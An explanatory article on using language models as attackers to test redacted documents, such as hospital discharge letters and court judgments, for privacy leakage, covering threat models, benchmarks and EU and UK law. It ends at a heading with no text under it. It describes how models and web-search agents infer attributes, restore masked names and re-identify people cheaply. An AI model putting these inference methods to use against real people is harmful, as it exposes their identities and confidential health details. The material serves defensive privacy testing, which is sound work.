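# Testing redacted text for privacy leakage with language models as attackers

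## Redacted text and the attacker who infers what was removed

Hospitals, courts and companies hold texts that researchers would like to study, but that describe people who never agreed to be studied. Before releasing such a text, its holder usually redacts it, which means that a clerk or a program deletes, masks or generalises the details that could identify someone. The aim is to produce anonymised text, from which nobody should be able to identify the people described. It is hard to tell whether a particular redaction achieves this just by looking at it.

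Before releasing a redacted text, its holder can test it for leakage by asking a capable language model to infer what is missing and comparing the model's answers with the original. The model stands in for an attacker, meaning any person or program that tries to learn a fact the release should hide, such as a name, an illness, or a company secret. Leakage is how much more the attacker knows about that fact with the released text than the attacker would have guessed without it.

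### One letter, before and after

Here is an invented discharge letter from an invented hospital.

> Mr Edwin Farrow, born 14 March 1963, of 8 Quay Lane, Ardmouth, came to us on 6 November 2024. He builds church organs and had fallen from a chapel gallery while tuning one. We repaired a broken hip. On the third day he became shaky and confused, and he told Dr Amin that he had drunk a bottle of spirits a day since his wife died. He went home to his sister on 19 November.

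And here is the same letter after redaction.

> Mr █████, aged 61, of █████, Ardmouth, came to us on █████. He builds church organs and had fallen from a chapel gallery while tuning one. We repaired his broken hip. On the third day he became shaky and confused, and he told Dr █████ that he had drunk a bottle of spirits a day since his wife died. He went home to his sister on █████.

The name and the street address are direct identifiers, which can each single out a person. In *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, Ochs and Habernal (2026) use one sample sentence to show how tools treat such identifiers differently. Some leave a gap, some print asterisks, some insert a tag such as "person", and some substitute an invented name. All of these methods leave the rest of the letter unchanged, and it is full of indirect identifiers,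 details that identify nobody alone but may do so in combination.

Suppose the hospital serves 300,000 people, and an attacker starts with all of them as the candidate pool.

| Detail still in the letter | People who fit | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 300,000 | 0 |
| "he" | 150,000 | 1.0 |
| aged 61 | 1,900 | 6.3 |
| lives in Ardmouth | 75 | 4.7 |
| builds church organs | 2 | 5.2 |
| fell from a chapel gallery | 1 | 1.0 |

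Each bit halves the pool of candidates. Picking one person out of 300,000 takes 18.2 bits, and the letter supplies all of them. The first three steps multiply population shares, but this doesn't work for the job. Organ builders are so rare that a national average would predict none among 75 men, but Ardmouth has an organ workshop, so there are two. The frequency of each detail alone does not predict how rare the combination is, so Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, insists on checking combinations against the whole population.

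The last two rows also need side information, meaning what the attacker knows or can look up besides the letter. A stranger with census tables can narrow the candidates no further than 75, but someone from the workshop or a reader of the local paper can narrow them to one. Such an attacker probably already knew Farrow's name, and learns about the drinking from the letter.

Details like the chapel gallery are hard to redact by rule because nobody can list them in advance. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) describes a search for indirect identifiers in about 89,000 discharge summaries from three hospitals in NHS Lothian, Scotland. Software grouped similar sentences into topics, and people then reviewed the topics and read the reports behind the suspicious ones. They found that such identifiers were rare and depended heavily on context.

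The hospital could also black out the town. Safe Harbor, a US standard for health records, includes locations among the 18 kinds of identifier to remove. But the remaining text can still reveal something about where a patient lives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, ran a standard de-identification program over notes from a large New York hospital and trained a model to predict each patient's borough. The model's AUC, a score where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, was 78.35 on the de-identified notes and 82.78 on the originals. With only the diagnosis as input, it was still 58.57. A diagnosis can hint at location because health and income cluster by neighbourhood, but a letter without it would be of little use to medical research.

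### From tables to free text

This kind of narrowing began with tables, long before language models. Using 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that 87% of the US population was probably unique by five-digit zip code, sex and date of birth. With town instead of zip code, the share was 53%, and with county it was 18%. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the zip code estimate with 2000 census data and got 63%. By either estimate, publishing those three columns together could put most people at risk of being identified.

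An attacker can put a name to a unique record only by matching it against a second list that has names. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, zip code, birth date and sex. Five zip codes, two sexes and a century of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, far more than the city's 54,805 voters. At the time, many states were collecting hospital data that included zip code, birth date and sex but no names.

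Sweeney's attack used fields that a publisher could identify beforehand and blur. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that publishers cannot always identify the revealing data in advance. Netflix had released the ratings of some 480,000 subscribers for a contest, without names, and had assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov simulated an attacker who knows eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days off. This was enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Hardly any two people have rated the same handful of films at the same times, so whichever ratings the attacker happens to know can serve as an identifier. In a much smaller test on real people,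 the algorithm matched two of a few dozen users of the public film site IMDb to Netflix records, with very strong statistical evidence but no outside confirmation.

A discharge letter resembles the Netflix data more than the voter roll, since any sentence in it may identify the patient. For years, free text was protected by the labour of attacking it, because somebody had to read it, notice the clue and know what it meant. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models could do this work. They collected the comments of 520 Reddit users, spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes such as location, income and sex, and asked nine models to infer the same attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4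 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. They estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time. Commercial anonymisation tools did not stop the inferences, because they do not remove slang or mentions of local habits.

A trained investigator could also have spotted the hook turn, but language models make such inferences cheaper, and they can now be used to identify people by name as well as to infer their attributes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for the person behind an account, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. At that rate, somebody could try to identify the patients in all of a hospital's 2,000 letters for at most $8,000, without having any particular patient in mind.

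### What the attacker may be after

Attacks on released text have different goals, and a success rate means little until one knows which goal it belongs to.

Attribute inference is guessing a property of a person from text. It is often easy because pronouns, kinship terms and words for roles survive de-identification and still reveal sex, relationships and occupation (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*). Jiang and colleagues trained a model that recovered patients' sex from de-identified notes with more than 99.7% accuracy, but sex accounts for only one of the eighteen bits in the table above.

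Re-identification links the text to the named person who wrote it or whom it describes. Jiang and colleagues first had models predict six attributes from each note: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the type of insurance. They then found everyone in the patient database who matched the predictions and calculated the chance that a random draw from that group would pick the right patient. At the best setting, the chance was 0.34%, against 0.0091% for an attacker who always guesses the most common values. On a test set of roughly 17,000 patients, that means about 58 people instead of one or two. The test makes the attack easier by supplying a complete list of patients, but harder by having the attacker ignore everything else in the note and draw at random. *DIRI* (2024), a system built on large language models, picked the right patient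 for 9% of redacted notes in a database of several thousand. The two rates come from different patient pools and methods, so the gap between them does not measure how much better one attacker is.

An attacker can also try to restore the exact words that were masked. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) built a program that searches a collection of background documents for passages related to the redacted text, has a language model use the best matches to fill one gap, and repeats until every gap is filled. It recovered as many as 80% of masked spans. The background collections ranged from an empty one to one that contained the original document, and accuracy rose as the collection held more information. The share of spans restored is a poor measure of harm. In Farrow's letter, a staff list might be enough to restore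 "Amin" without bringing the attacker any closer to identifying the patient.

The remaining goal is to tell which of several source texts produced a release. For ordinary redaction this is trivial, because anyone who holds the originals can match them by the words that remain. It becomes a real test when a program rewrites the whole text with random changes, as some do to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one input can affect the output. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, gave a language model a rewritten sentence and two candidate sources. For the rewrite "moving from india to salt washing", the model correctly chose a request for flights from Indianapolis to Seattle, Washington, over the question "what is bna". Few real attackers have such a pair of candidates, but using one lets the tester know the prior exactly. The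 prior is the chance of being right without seeing the release, which is 50% for two equally likely candidates.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

Suppose a model that has never seen Farrow's original letter reads the redacted version and answers "Edwin Farrow". It is unlikely to have picked him by luck from 300,000 people, so the redacted letter, together with whatever the model knew or looked up, must contain enough information to identify him. One correct answer shows this even if ten other models fail on the same letter.

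If the model answers that it cannot tell, the hospital learns that this model failed with this prompt, these search tools and this budget. The result is very little evidence about human readers such as Farrow's colleague at the workshop, who would recognize Farrow from the letter in ten seconds. It also doesn't cover next year's model, which will be able to read the same letter because the hospital cannot recall copies that strangers have already made.

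*DIRI* treats a note as de-identified once its own system can no longer pick out the patient. That may be a workable rule for when to stop redacting, but as a definition it mistakes the limits of one program for a property of the text. The attack by Jiang and colleagues shows how misleading this could be in practice, because their attacker was BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They rightly call their 0.34% a conservative lower bound. Even if BERT had found nothing, a stronger model could have inferred just as much from the notes.

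### Leaks from the text and leaks from the model

A correct answer shows that the redacted text leaks information only if the model inferred the answer from that text. Language models also memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on the unredacted letter can fill in the missing words from memory. Memorisation is also a privacy problem, but better redaction will not fix it.

Ochs and Habernal use a 2023 experiment by Lukas and colleagues to show how a model's memory of its training data can be mistaken for leakage from redacted text. Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on original documents, then masked the names in those documents and had the models fill them in. The models got up to 15% of the names of persons right in a collection of company emails and up to 18% in court cases. When the documents were run through the masking program before training, the models got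 none right. The models had therefore memorized the names, and the experiment was not evidence that the masked text revealed them. Ochs and Habernal raise the same objection to the 80% reported by Charpentier and Lison, because their models' training data most likely included the Wikipedia biographies and court rulings. The objection is weaker for the synthetic clinical notes in that study.

Memorisation threatens people whose data were in the training set, whereas inference, as Staab and colleagues stress, works on any text given to the model. Hospital letters are good test material in this respect because they have normally never been online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. If the model has memorised a newspaper report of an accident in an Ardmouth chapel, the test can allow this, because the report is side information that a human attacker could also have read.

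### The hospital's test

The hospital that treated Farrow wants to publish 2,000 discharge letters, one per patient, for research on accidents and recovery. Its clerks have removed names, addresses, exact dates and staff names, but left ages, towns, jobs and the course of treatment because researchers need them. Before deciding whether to publish, the hospital draws 300 letters at random and has a language model try to infer what was removed. It holds the originals, so it can mark every answer right or wrong. The sample has to be random because the hospital wants to draw conclusions about the 1,700 untested letters, which it could not do from a hand-picked set of easy or difficult ones.

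The hospital first writes down which facts it is protecting and from whom, since a curious neighbour and an insurance company know and want different things. It does this before running any attack, because if it chose the facts afterwards, it could always pick one that the model happened to miss. Next, it makes sure that the true answers are on file and that the attacking model cannot have seen them. It then builds the attacker, runs it on the 300 letters and scores the guesses against what the same attacker would have guessed with no letter at all. From the score it calculates a lower bound on the true leakage. If the redaction method comes with a formal guarantee, a proof that limits leakage for every attacker within stated assumptions, the hospital compares the lower bound with that limit. If the attack found little, the hospital has to work out whether the letters are safe or the attacker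 was weak. Finally, it decides whether to publish the letters, redact them further or restrict access.

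## Choosing the protected facts and the attacker to test against

The hospital left the mention of drinking in the redacted letter about Edwin Farrow because researchers who study falls want to know about alcohol. The hospital wants to hide that the drinker is Farrow. A model that only repeats the age, town or job in the letter has not revealed anything the hospital meant to protect, although it can use those details to infer his name.

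The letter also mentions Farrow's late wife, his sister and Dr Amin. A reader who identifies Farrow can probably identify his sister too, and learn that she lives with a heavy drinker. The hospital therefore lists the protected facts for each person. It may decide that Dr Amin's name matters little, since the hospital's website lists its doctors, but it has to settle the whole list before the test.

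### Why counting removed identifiers is not enough

Developers of redaction software usually report what share of the identifying details in a text their program found. Mozes and Kleinberg (2021), in *No Intruder, no Validity*, object that a single missed detail can still reveal who the person is. In one of their examples, a program replaces a politician's name, country, office and two dates but leaves the nickname "Iron Lady". It catches five of the six details, but most readers will still recognise Margaret Thatcher.

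The count also rests on the assumption that people become unidentifiable once the listed details are gone. The only way to test that is to try to identify them. Mozes and Kleinberg therefore want evaluators to measure how well a program detects identifying details, how much redaction distorts later analysis of the text, and whether a motivated intruder can still identify anyone. They found that earlier work had ignored the intruder. To test this, they suggested recruiting people online, letting them search the web, and counting how often they named the right person. Evaluators can now use a language model instead of recruits.

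*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score on the same texts. The researchers assembled 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online posts, which together mention 1,712 people. Annotators recorded 7,040 facts that a reader could infer about these people, in 15 categories including name, age, education and marital status. The researchers then ran four anonymisation methods on all the judgments and 151 of the posts, and gave the results to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model listed the people in each text and then guessed the facts about each one. A correct guess scored one point, and a vaguer one, such as California for Los Angeles, scored half a point.

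On the court judgments, one program masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones, yet it protected only 33% of the facts. After an anonymiser removes "lawyer", for instance, the phrase "representing the applicant" still reveals the profession, which implies a university degree. Prompting GPT-4.1 to redact eight kinds of detail protected 67% of the facts.

But some of the attacker's correct answers did not come from the redacted text. Oh and colleagues did not subtract what the model would have guessed correctly without the text, and a guess at someone's sex is right about half the time. The judgments are also public, so the model may have memorized some of them. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because two other attacking models ranked them almost identically.

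Oh and colleagues summarise protection in two ways. O is the number of facts about a person that a reader could infer from the original text, and A is the attacker's score for that person on the anonymised text.

> Collective protection rate = 1 − (sum of A over all people) ÷ (sum of O over all people)
>
> Individual protection rate = average over all people of (1 − A ÷ O)

In their worked example, a document describes three people with four, two and three facts. The attacker scores 2 points on the first person and 1.5 on the second, and does not detect the third. The collective rate is 1 − 3.5/9, or 61%, and the individual rate is the average of 50%, 25% and 100%, or 58%. The second person has lost three-quarters of their protected information, even though both averages look tolerable. A hospital that reports only an average could miss this, so it should also look at the worst-protected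 person in each letter.

Redaction aimed at one person can leave others exposed. One of the four methods has a model repeatedly attack a text and remove the clues about one chosen person. When run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the court judgments, it protected 47% of the facts about the applicant, the person who brought the case, but only 36% of the facts about everyone. The second figure includes the applicant, so the rate for the other people alone must be even lower. The pattern reversed in the online posts, because the same edit often protects several people in a short text. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides something about both spouses.

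Discharge letters could reveal facts about patients or their relatives, so the hospital has to score the two groups separately and make clear which person each question concerns. Duong and colleagues warn that when a text describes several people, a model may answer a question about one of them from clues about another.

### Whom the law counts as an attacker

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the data's holder or by another person. That likelihood depends on cost, time and technology, including technological developments.

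The recital does not make clear whose means count. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the auditing firm Deloitte 1,104 comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. Each comment carried a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could match the codes to names. The Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU bodies, argued that the comments were personal data in anyone's hands because the Board could still identify who wrote them.

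The court disagreed. If a recipient cannot identify anyone, even by cross-checking other sources, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The risk of identification is too small to count if the law forbids identification or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. But the CJEU also held that the Board's duty to tell people about the possible recipients of their comments did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify anyone from them. The case arose under the regulation for EU bodies, which uses the same wording as the GDPR on this point.

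This helps a hospital that gives letters to one research institute under strict controls much more than a hospital that publishes them. The court treats data as personal for a particular transfer if the recipients may have reasonable means of identifying someone, and anyone might download a public file. In an earlier case about a press release that did not name its subject, the court asked whether readers could identify the person by combining the text with information on the internet.

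In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-by-recipient test to the GDPR. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the compromise text that the Council presidency circulated on 21 May 2026 drops this test. In June the proposal was still before the Council, where the member states negotiate.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation. The draft lists rogue employees, friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, unethical companies, criminals and intelligence agencies as possible attackers, though not all of them matter in every case. The EDPB cautions against dismissing an attacker for "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change,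 and people can identify someone by accident. For example, Farrow's colleague could recognise him while reading the letters for some other reason.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), bases its test on a motivated intruder. Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries, public documents and, in the current version, generative AI chatbots, and who may question people with additional knowledge. The guidance has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

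Mozes and Kleinberg based their intruder on a 2012 version of this test. They assumed the intruder had no privileged knowledge, to exclude cases such as a physician who knows that only one patient has a certain condition. The ICO now considers doctors unlikely intruders because professional rules bind them, but it wants publishers to consider what relatives and colleagues know.

Neither regulator counts a lucky guess as identification. The EDPB gives the example of a method that gets one employee's salary right without revealing which of its answers is right. But if the attacker can tell which answer is right, one right answer counts as identification, and the release as a whole is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. If an attacker could identify 0.5% of the 2,000 patients, that would be ten people. The hospital should therefore have its test attacker give a confidence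 level for each name.

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows two routes for de-identifying health records, which Ochs and Habernal summarise. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes the 18 listed kinds of identifier and doesn't have to test any attacker. Under expert determination, an expert judges whether the risk of re-identification is low. An attack test is more useful for expert determination, because the expert can treat its result as evidence.

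### Turning an attacker into test settings

"A curious neighbour" is too vague a description of the attacker to test against. The hospital has to specify the attacker's goal, side information, tools, candidate pool, budget and knowledge of the redaction rule, because each of these can change the test result for the same letter.

A stranger who has Farrow's letter and wants his name must pick him out of 300,000 people, which takes 18.2 bits of information. A neighbour who knows Farrow and wants his letter needs only 11 bits, because there are 2,000 letters. Searching them for the word "organ" may be enough. This works best if the neighbour knows that Farrow's letter is in the release, since otherwise the letter they find might be about the other organ builder in Ardmouth. The ICO therefore wants publishers to consider whether an intruder is after a particular person and knows that the data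 include that person.

An attacker needs side information to make use of a clue. The ICO's list of obvious sources includes church records and local newspapers, either of which might mention work on a chapel organ. Personal knowledge is harder to establish, so the ICO advises starting with recorded information. A tester can make any redaction look better by withholding such documents from the attacker, as Charpentier and Lison's results with different background collections suggest.

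A model without web search relies on its training, which is unlikely to have covered the staff of a small workshop. With search, it might find the workshop's website in seconds. A tool that an ordinary neighbour could not operate may still belong in the test, because people can pay for skills they lack. The EDPB describes a business partner who cannot carry out a re-identification technique but could easily hire someone who can. The regulators also expect AI agents to make such attacks faster and cheaper.

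The candidate pool determines how likely an attacker is to guess correctly before reading the text. A random guess among 300,000 people is almost never right, but a random guess from a list of 20 patients is right 5% of the time, and a model that notices only sex and approximate age will do far better than that. If the hospital supplies such a list, it cannot compare the success rate with that of an attacker who has to search a whole town. The hospital's list also always contains the right patient, while a real attacker may not know that the right person is among the candidates.

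It is easy to set the attacker's budget too low. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost up to four dollars per profile. At that rate per letter, the hospital can attack all 300 letters for $1,200, but a stalker or a journalist with one target could spend $1,200 on a single letter. The budget also includes the number of guesses. An attacker allowed to name five people per letter will be right more often than an attacker allowed to name one, but will also accuse more of the wrong people.

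The attacker should normally know the redaction rule. The hospital will probably publish the rule with the letters, because researchers need to know what the clerks removed. The EDPB also includes information about the anonymisation process among the things from which an attacker may draw inferences. Suppose the hospital had moved all dates in a letter by the same number of days instead of blacking them out. An attacker who knew this and found the true date of the accident in a newspaper could work out all the other dates. In an experiment by Duong and colleagues, a model also recovered more once they had explained the rule to it.

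### How much the attacker should know

The most demanding attacker to test against is one who already holds the original. Ochs and Habernal discuss a 2022 study in which Weitzenboeck and colleagues anonymised court documents against this attacker, following the strictest reading of the GDPR. So little useful text survived that the result was worthless. Many holders are legally required to keep their originals, so someone will always have a copy. Ochs and Habernal conclude that, on this reading, no release can be both lawful and useful.

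The 2025 ruling weakens the strict reading. The court refused to treat data as personal for everyone merely because somebody holds the key. Testing against this attacker also wouldn't measure any leakage, because someone who holds Farrow's original letter learns nothing from the redacted one.

Testing against a realistic attacker lets the hospital keep more of the text, but the hospital has to guess correctly who will read it and what they know. The EDPB acknowledges the risk of guessing wrong in what it calls the contextual approach, which assesses each possible attacker's actual means. An assessor who overlooks someone's means may wrongly declare the data anonymous. The simplified approach ignores differences between attackers and may treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests combining the two by first checking whether identification is possible at all, and then whether anyone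 is reasonably likely to manage it.

How much a holder can exclude at that second stage depends on how it releases the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a medical table on a secure system. It concludes that even after a leak, the table is extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows the patients personally, so it excludes friends and relatives. A hospital that publishes letters on the web cannot exclude them, and the ICO wants very robust anonymisation for public releases.

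For published letters, the strongest attacker worth testing is therefore someone who knows a lot about the patient but not the protected fact, such as Farrow's colleague at the workshop. The hospital could try to keep the colleague from recognising Farrow by changing "builds church organs" to "skilled manual trade" and the chapel gallery to "a height". But the letter may still be the only one about a man of 61 from Ardmouth with a broken hip. To defeat the colleague, the clerks might have to remove either the drinking or the town, age and injury, but researchers want all of these details.

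This is a good reason to test a stranger and an acquaintance separately. If only the acquaintance can recover the protected facts, the hospital may still be able to share the letters with researchers who are unlikely to know the patients. A single success rate for both attackers would hide that option.

### A threat model for the hospital letters

The hospital writes the following before it runs any model.

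| | Stranger | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Name the patient in a given letter | Find a given patient's letter and learn something new from it |
| Protected facts | Names of the patient and any relatives | Addiction, mental illness and anything else the patient told staff in confidence |
| Side information | Anything public, including newspapers, social media and the electoral roll | The same, plus the patient's name, age, town and job and a sentence about the accident |
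| Tools | A leading language model with web search and the ability to run code | The same |
| Candidate pool | The 300,000 people the hospital serves, without a list | All 2,000 redacted letters |
| Budget | $4 per letter, but $200 for each of 20 letters drawn at random from the 300 | The same amounts per patient |
| Redaction rule | Known in full | Known in full |
| Answer | One name per person, with a stated confidence, or "don't know" | One letter, with a stated confidence, or "don't know" |

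The test covers the 300 sampled patients in both columns, but the acquaintance searches all 2,000 letters for each of them. Searching only the sample would make the task too easy, because a patient who stands out among 300 may closely resemble someone else among 2,000. The 20 expensive attempts test whether a larger budget helps the attacker. If the model identifies many more patients for $200 than for $4, the cheap runs have underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

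The hospital has a clerk who has not seen the redacted letters write down what each acquaintance knows. The clerk is asked to use ordinary words, because phrases copied from the original would let the model match letters by wording alone. The same test can be run for an insurer, using notes on what it knows, such as a name, a birth date and the operation it paid for.

The hospital also records which attackers it will not test against. These are employees with access to the originals, who would learn nothing from the redacted versions, and intelligence agencies, whose records it cannot imitate. Doctors' names stay redacted, but recovering one does not count as a success for the attacker. The hospital then dates the document, adds the results that would make it withhold the letters, and gives a copy to someone outside the project before the first run.

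## Finding test texts whose true answers are known

To score an attack, a tester has to know the right answers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on redacted interviews with 33 scientists without knowing who the scientists were. The agent named 11 people. The researchers rejected two matches because details in the interviews contradicted them. The other nine looked right to the researchers, but they could not confirm them.

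Most testers avoid this problem by starting with texts whose true answers they already know. These texts come from five sources, but none of them are quite like the texts people want to release.

| Source of the true answers | How the attack tends to look | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public records, redacted again | Too strong | The model may have read the originals |
| Online profiles with their links removed | Too strong | The owners were not trying to hide |
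| One person's writing, split in two | Too strong | The halves resemble each other more than two separate accounts would |
| Synthetic texts | Too strong or too weak | The clues are as easy or as hard as the author made them |
| Private data, tested inside an institution | Slightly too weak | Correct guesses count as wrong if the answer key lacks them |

### Public records, redacted again

Several collections of real medical notes are public, but Ochs and Habernal point out that their publishers removed or replaced the identifiers before release, so the true answers are missing. Court judgments often still contain the names. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) collected 1,268 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which names applicants unless they ask for anonymity.

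Twelve law students spent about 800 hours marking up the judgments. For each one, a student received the introduction, the statement of facts and the name of one person to protect. The student marked every personal detail, then decided which ones to remove by considering what a motivated outsider could learn about that person from public sources. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reports that 63% of the marked words belonged to indirect identifiers, 4.4% belonged to direct ones, and the rest could stay in the text. A tester can mask what the students marked, or run a redaction program over the judgments, and then attack the result.

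Pilán and colleagues left out judgments that the court had anonymised before publication, which include many of the most sensitive ones, such as cases about children. They also left out all judgments after 2018, because applicants can still ask for anonymity later. The people in TAB therefore let a court publish their names, and an attacker may find more about them online than about a typical hospital patient. The Wikipedia biographies used in earlier tests are worse in this respect, because their subjects are well known and other websites copy the text.

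Companies and governments also want to hide facts that are not about anyone's identity. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) took 514 texts from three public collections: emails from the energy company Enron, emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and student essays. They split the content into 8,053 propositions, including ones a reader would have to infer, and wrote 187 policies stating what must stay secret. In one email, an Enron employee looks for a loan to build 134 apartments in San Marcos. One proposition is that he wants a loan the investors do not have to guarantee personally, and a policy on financial information might forbid revealing that. A language model drafted the propositions and policies, and two experts corrected them.

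After a program redacts a text, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each proposition can still be inferred from it. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that can no longer be inferred, and the utility score is the share of harmless ones that still can. Simple masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive propositions, depending on which of eleven models chose the words to mask. GPT-5-mini got the highest security score, 80.9%, by rewriting each text twice, but this preserved just 37.6% of the harmless propositions.

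These scores come from an easier task than a real attacker's. The judging model is given the secret and checks whether the text supports it, whereas an attacker has to come up with the secret first. The judging model may also have memorized the Enron emails, which have been online for two decades. Jeon and colleagues warn that it could then mark a fact as still present after redaction had removed it. Both problems make redaction look worse than it is. Jeon and colleagues also describe their test as a practical lower bound on security, but a failed attack cannot establish one.

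### How published attacks overstate the risk

Ochs and Habernal argue that most published attacks on redacted text are flawed because the attacker already had the answer or could look it up. One of their examples is an attack on rulings of Switzerland's federal supreme court. The researchers first identified people in seven rulings by hand, using news articles about the cases. They then mixed those articles with irrelevant ones, had a program retrieve the five most relevant for each ruling, and asked GPT-4 for the name. It was right for five of the seven rulings. Ochs and Habernal object that the names were already public, so no redaction of the ruling could have protected the people involved. The success rate also can't be generalized to other rulings, because the researchers chose seven in which they could already identify people.

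In another attack, GPT-3 recognised 59% of the celebrities in redacted biographies. Ochs and Habernal show that ChatGPT can name one of them, the actress Emma Watson, from a few keywords. They also note that the redacted description of her, an actress and activist famous for one film franchise, fits Angelina Jolie equally well. If the biography had been Jolie's, the same redacted text would have looked safer because the model's answer would have been wrong.

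The clearest sign of memorisation comes from an attack on Wikipedia biographies, in which a model sometimes named the subject after a program had masked 95% of the words. The model was trained on Wikipedia and then again on the biographies. It is hard to see how else it could identify a person from the remaining 5%, though its developers thought memorisation unlikely.

Some successful attacks are wrongly counted as privacy leaks. When Charpentier and Lison attacked redacted court cases, their program restored the name J. Wołąsiewicz. He was the Polish government's representative and appears in many of the court's judgments, so hiding his name protected nobody's privacy.

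### Two tests on texts the model had probably never read

Ochs and Habernal then ran two small attacks of their own on texts unlikely to be in any model's training data. One set contained 28 Czech court notices from October 2018. Czech courts link to such notices for at most 30 days, but these files had stayed on the server, and the researchers found them by luck. The other set contained transcripts of 41 travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views, that had appeared on YouTube after the release of the attacking model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

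They translated the Czech notices into English and masked both sets with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction program. The model received one document at a time and made three guesses for each masked span. A guess counted only if it matched the original exactly.

| | Czech notices | Travel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Masked spans | 805 | 1,120 |
| Restored within three guesses | 5.5% | 19% |
| Names of people restored | 0.8% | 15.5% |
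| Highest rate in one document | 36% | 51.5% |

Even these rates overstate the danger to the people in the texts. The 0.8% for Czech names is two spans out of 243. Ochs and Habernal trace both to a sentence that occurred three times in one notice. Presidio had missed the name in one occurrence, so the model only had to copy it. In the videos, most of the restored names were those of famous or religious figures, such as Buddha and Monty Python. The model never recovered the names video makers gave when introducing themselves. It did better with places, and inferred that a family was in New York and near Times Square from a mention of an "I Love NY" gift shop and giant billboards.

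On the other hand, the attack was weak. It used one prompt, a mid-sized model and no web search, and the translation may have obscured some clues. A determined attacker could also search the web for a sentence from the transcript, which might lead to the video itself.

### When the model's memory belongs in the test

A natural reply to Ochs and Habernal is that real attackers use the same models and read the same newspapers, so anything useful a model has memorized about a patient is available to a criminal too. A tester should count such a success only if a real attacker would have the same knowledge about the texts awaiting release.

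If the model was trained on the original of a test document, it has an advantage that no real attacker would have against the hospital's letters, because nobody outside the hospital has read their originals. The tester should discard any success that comes from this advantage. The model may still use general knowledge, such as what Times Square looks like, and newspaper reports about the patient, since both are available to everyone.

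Ochs and Habernal would exclude the newspaper report because its contents are already public. That is reasonable if the redacted text adds nothing to the report. But a report on Edwin Farrow's fall would leave out his drinking, and an attacker could use the report to find his letter and learn about it there. News reports have been used this way on real hospital data. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study of Washington State discharge records, which listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but not the patient's identity. The press coverage was enough to single out the records of 35 of the 81 patients who had been named in the news.

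Famous people should be treated separately in these tests, because an attack's success rate on them does not carry over to little-known people. The threat to celebrities is still real. A model can use what it learned about a celebrity in training to identify them in redacted text, which should concern any hospital that has treated one.

In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) show how much the choice of background knowledge matters. They attacked the same 127 TAB judgments twice with the same small model. The model could search court summaries, legal reports and similar material in one run, and the original judgments in the other.

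| | General background | Originals available |
|---|---|---|
| All masked spans restored | 15.3% | 57.2% |
| Direct identifiers restored | 6.6% | 81.5% |

For a hospital whose originals stay private, only the left-hand column is relevant, and even those figures may be a little high, because the background included articles that another model had written from the judgments. In that column, the model restored only 6.6% of the direct identifiers, fewer than it would have if it had memorised the applicants' names. A larger model might remember more.

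### Checking what the model already knew

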